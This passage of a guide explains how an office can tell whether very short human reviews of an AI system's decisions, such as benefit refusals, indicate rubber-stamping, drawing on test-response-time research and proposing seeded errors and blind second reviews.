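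Timing 40 reviews gives only a rough floor. The share of careful reviews that fall below the second-shortest of 40 could plausibly be from 0.6% to 13%, which means between 12 and 260 false warnings on 2,000 refusals. Timing 200 reviews and using the tenth-shortest narrows the range to roughly 2% to 8%. People who know they are being timed may work more slowly than usual, which would set the floor too high.

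Kovrr's *Human in the loop*, a software vendor's blog post, compares the median review time with the time needed to read the inputs. That comparison can show when most of an office's reviews are too short. If only a third are too short, the median may still look acceptable, so the office also needs to measure the share of reviews that are shorter than the reading time.

### How test designers detect rapid guessing

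Educational testers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Students taking a computer-based test that doesn't count towards their grade sometimes click an answer before they could have read the question. *Modeling Item Response Times With a Two-State Mixture Model* (Schnipke and Scrams, 1997) described response times as a mixture of two behaviours, guessing rapidly and trying to solve the question. On a graph of the times for one question, the guesses can form a narrow peak at a few seconds, followed by a dip and then a broad hump for the real attempts.

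Test designers set a separate threshold for each question, because a student might need five seconds to solve a simple sum and a minute to read a passage. They can look for the dip between the peaks, or estimate a minimum from the length of the question, as in the reading-speed calculation. Wise and Ma (2012), in *Setting Response Time Thresholds for a CAT Item Pool*, proposed using 10% of the average time students spend on the question, up to a maximum of ten seconds. If students spend an average of 40 seconds on a question, its threshold would be four seconds.

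These thresholds are deliberately low. They identify answers given with almost no effort, so a student can exceed the threshold and still have read carelessly. An office could set a very short threshold for approvals that can't have involved any review and a longer one for reviews that were probably incomplete.

Designers can also check a threshold against accuracy. Blind guesses on a four-option question should be right about a quarter of the time, so designers can look for the response time at which answers become clearly more accurate than that. An organisation needs to adapt this check for oversight, because if a system is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything unread is too, and fast reviews will look excellent. The organisation should instead compare review times with the catch rate on seeded errors, which is zero for someone who approves everything.

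Wise and Kong (2005), in *Response Time Effort*, turned the thresholds into a score for each student:

response time effort = questions answered at or above their thresholds / all questions

The same score works for reviewers if the office calculates it separately for each type of decision. Suppose a caseworker spends at least the minimum time on 170 of 180 address checks but on only 5 of 20 refusals. The overall score is 87.5% (175 of 200), which looks respectable, but the score for refusals is 25%.

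### Evidence that speed costs accuracy

Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of speed directly in *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*. Five radiologists interpreted CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The rate of major misses was 10% at normal speed and 26.6% at the faster speed.

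The experiment included only five radiologists, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But the researchers imposed the speed, so easier cases are a less likely explanation than they would be in ordinary records. The experiment is some evidence that rushing people causes mistakes. It does not support a 30-second threshold in particular, because it compared radiologists with their own normal pace, and a CT scan normally takes minutes to interpret. The radiologists also interpreted the scans themselves, whereas someone checking an AI's output starts with a suggested answer.

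Rushing a review could be more dangerous when the system has already suggested an answer. The EDPS describes a 2017 paper on decision support in aviation and other settings, in which Cummings argues that time pressure can worsen automation bias.

Records of ordinary work are harder to interpret because reviewers choose how long to spend on each case. They spend longer on hard cases, which they also get wrong more often, so an office could find more mistakes among its ten-minute reviews than its one-minute reviews even if extra time always helps. Fast reviewers may also be the most experienced. In the simulation of drug alerts with university students, time spent on an alert was not associated with responding correctly.

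To test whether review time matters for a particular decision type, an organisation could give randomly chosen reviewers a smaller daily quota for a month and plant the same errors in everyone's queue. If the reviewers with more time catch no more errors than the others, something else is probably causing the misses, such as the information shown on the screen.

### Innocent reasons for a short review

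A review may be short because the caseworker already knows the case. If a claimant phoned in the morning to explain that their job had ended, the caseworker might need only a few seconds that afternoon to override a refusal based on the old payroll record. A review can also be short when a case returns after a correction and the reviewer has to check only one changed line. Earlier contact with the file should appear in the records, so an analyst can add up all the time a person has spent on a case instead of looking only at the last visit.

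A review logged at under 30 seconds may have taken longer, because some of the work can happen outside the logged screen. A doctor may study a scan in one program and approve the report in another, and a caseworker may print a long file or discuss it with a colleague before opening the approval page. The log then records only the time spent on the approval step. This explanation is easy to give and sometimes hard to check, but other systems often keep access records that can help verify it.

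A review of under 30 seconds can be adequate when a single fact decides the case. If an application lacks a required signature, the reviewer doesn't need to read the other 20 pages. Overrides can also be quick because one clear error is enough to reject an output, whereas approving it properly means checking everything that could be wrong. An office should therefore compare review times for approvals and overrides separately. If it pools them, a reviewer who quickly catches obvious mistakes may look careless.

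A short review may also mean that the case was misclassified. If an office classifies every refusal as complex, that category will include refusals for a missing signature, for which ten seconds could be plenty. If one subgroup of cases accounts for most of the short reviews, it probably needs its own decision type and minimum review time.

The meaning of a warning depends on how often these explanations apply. Suppose an office reviews 1,000 complex cases, and reviewers take under 30 seconds on 90% of the cases they don't read and 5% of those they review properly.

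| Cases not properly reviewed | Short reviews among them | Short reviews among the rest | Share of warnings that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

The threshold detects unread cases equally well in both rows. In a careful office, though, most warnings concern people who did nothing wrong, so a manager who disciplines staff on the warning alone will usually be mistaken.

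### Why a minimum time may only produce waiting

The practitioner guide recommends disabling the accept button for 15 to 60 seconds, depending on the complexity of the case, to stop people from approving cases in bulk.

A mandatory 30-second delay prevents the fastest clicks and may give a reviewer about to approve by reflex a moment to notice a problem. But the software can't make reviewers spend that time on the case. They can read email, or open several cases at once and let the timers run together. On 200 cases a day, the delay takes up to 100 minutes, some of which would be better spent on the hard cases.

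A timer that blocks approval for the first 30 seconds also makes the log less informative. Before the timer, the office could see that a reviewer approved 40% of refusals within five seconds. Afterwards, those approvals appear at 31 or 32 seconds, alongside short but genuine reviews. A cluster just above the minimum suggests that people are waiting for the button, but the log no longer shows which of them would have read the case anyway. The average review time rises, and a manager could easily report this as an improvement.

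Before adding a timer, the office should check whether its targets leave enough time. In seven hours of reviewing, a caseworker can review 120 refusals at the 210-second minimum. If the target is 200, the caseworker has 126 seconds for each and can't meet both the target and the minimum, even with a warning screen.

For work that isn't time-sensitive, the EDPS suggests having reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. This requires them to do part of the task, and disagreements between the two decisions give the office useful data. However, the method didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound trial, and reviewers can enter a careless first decision. An office that adopts it should test it with seeded errors, as it would any other change.

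### What to check after a warning

Suppose 12 caseworkers at the benefits office review 2,000 refusals in one month, 300 of them in under 30 seconds. If the decisions are hard to reverse, the office should hold the letters for those 300 refusals while it investigates.

An investigation of the short reviews should begin with how the software measured the time, since a batch approval or faulty timestamps could produce all 300. If the times are sound, it should look at the distribution for each decision type and each reviewer. One caseworker accounts for 150 of the short reviews, nearly all of them refusals for a missing signature, which belong in a separate decision type. Another accounts for 90, which are spread across every kind of refusal and need a closer look. The remaining 60 are scattered among the other ten caseworkers.

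Next, the office should check which evidence the caseworker opened. If the log shows that the caseworker opened neither the payslips nor the payroll record in 70 of the 90 cases, the main innocent explanation left is that the caseworker already knew the claimants, which records of earlier contact can confirm or rule out. Opening a document is weak evidence of a review, because people can open files without reading them, but failing to open the only document that could justify a refusal is much stronger evidence that the caseworker did not review the case.

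If the system displays a confidence score, the office can also check whether caseworkers override low-confidence outputs more often than high-confidence ones. Similar override rates suggest that they ignore the score. They may be right to ignore it if it has little relation to the system's accuracy, so the office should check that too.

None of this shows that the decisions were wrong, so the office needs a second review. It could give an experienced colleague the 90 short cases mixed with 90 similar refusals that took longer, without revealing the durations or the original decisions. The EDPS calls two independent assessments a parallel version of the "four-eyes principle" and notes that this keeps the first judgment from influencing the second. A third person should settle disagreements, because the second reviewer can also be mistaken.

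Suppose this process finds 14 wrong refusals among the short reviews and 5 among the others. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large, and the office must correct all 19 decisions in any case. If it finds 5 in each group, the short reviews were no worse than the rest, though both groups could still contain errors that the reviewers should have caught.

Seeded errors then test whether the caseworker notices wrong refusals in normal work. As the coding-agent experiment showed, they can reveal a low catch rate that isn't visible in approval figures. The office must intercept every planted case before it affects a real person, and should also plant correct refusals so that a caseworker who rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score. If 15% of reviews are short, 50 seeded errors spread across all the caseworkers will produce only seven or eight short reviews of a seeded error, too few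 to conclude much. The office will learn more if it concentrates some of them on the caseworker in question and on a few colleagues for comparison.

If a caseworker catches 45 of 50 seeded errors in about 20 seconds each, the 30-second floor is too high for those errors, and the office should lower it unless subtler ones get through. If the catch rate is low only in short reviews, the office should examine workload and targets first. Kovrr points out that regulation may require a human review even when it performs badly, in which case the organisation has to improve the review rather than remove it. If caseworkers who take ten minutes miss as many seeded errors as those who take 20 seconds, the office should change the information it gives them before asking anyone to slow down.
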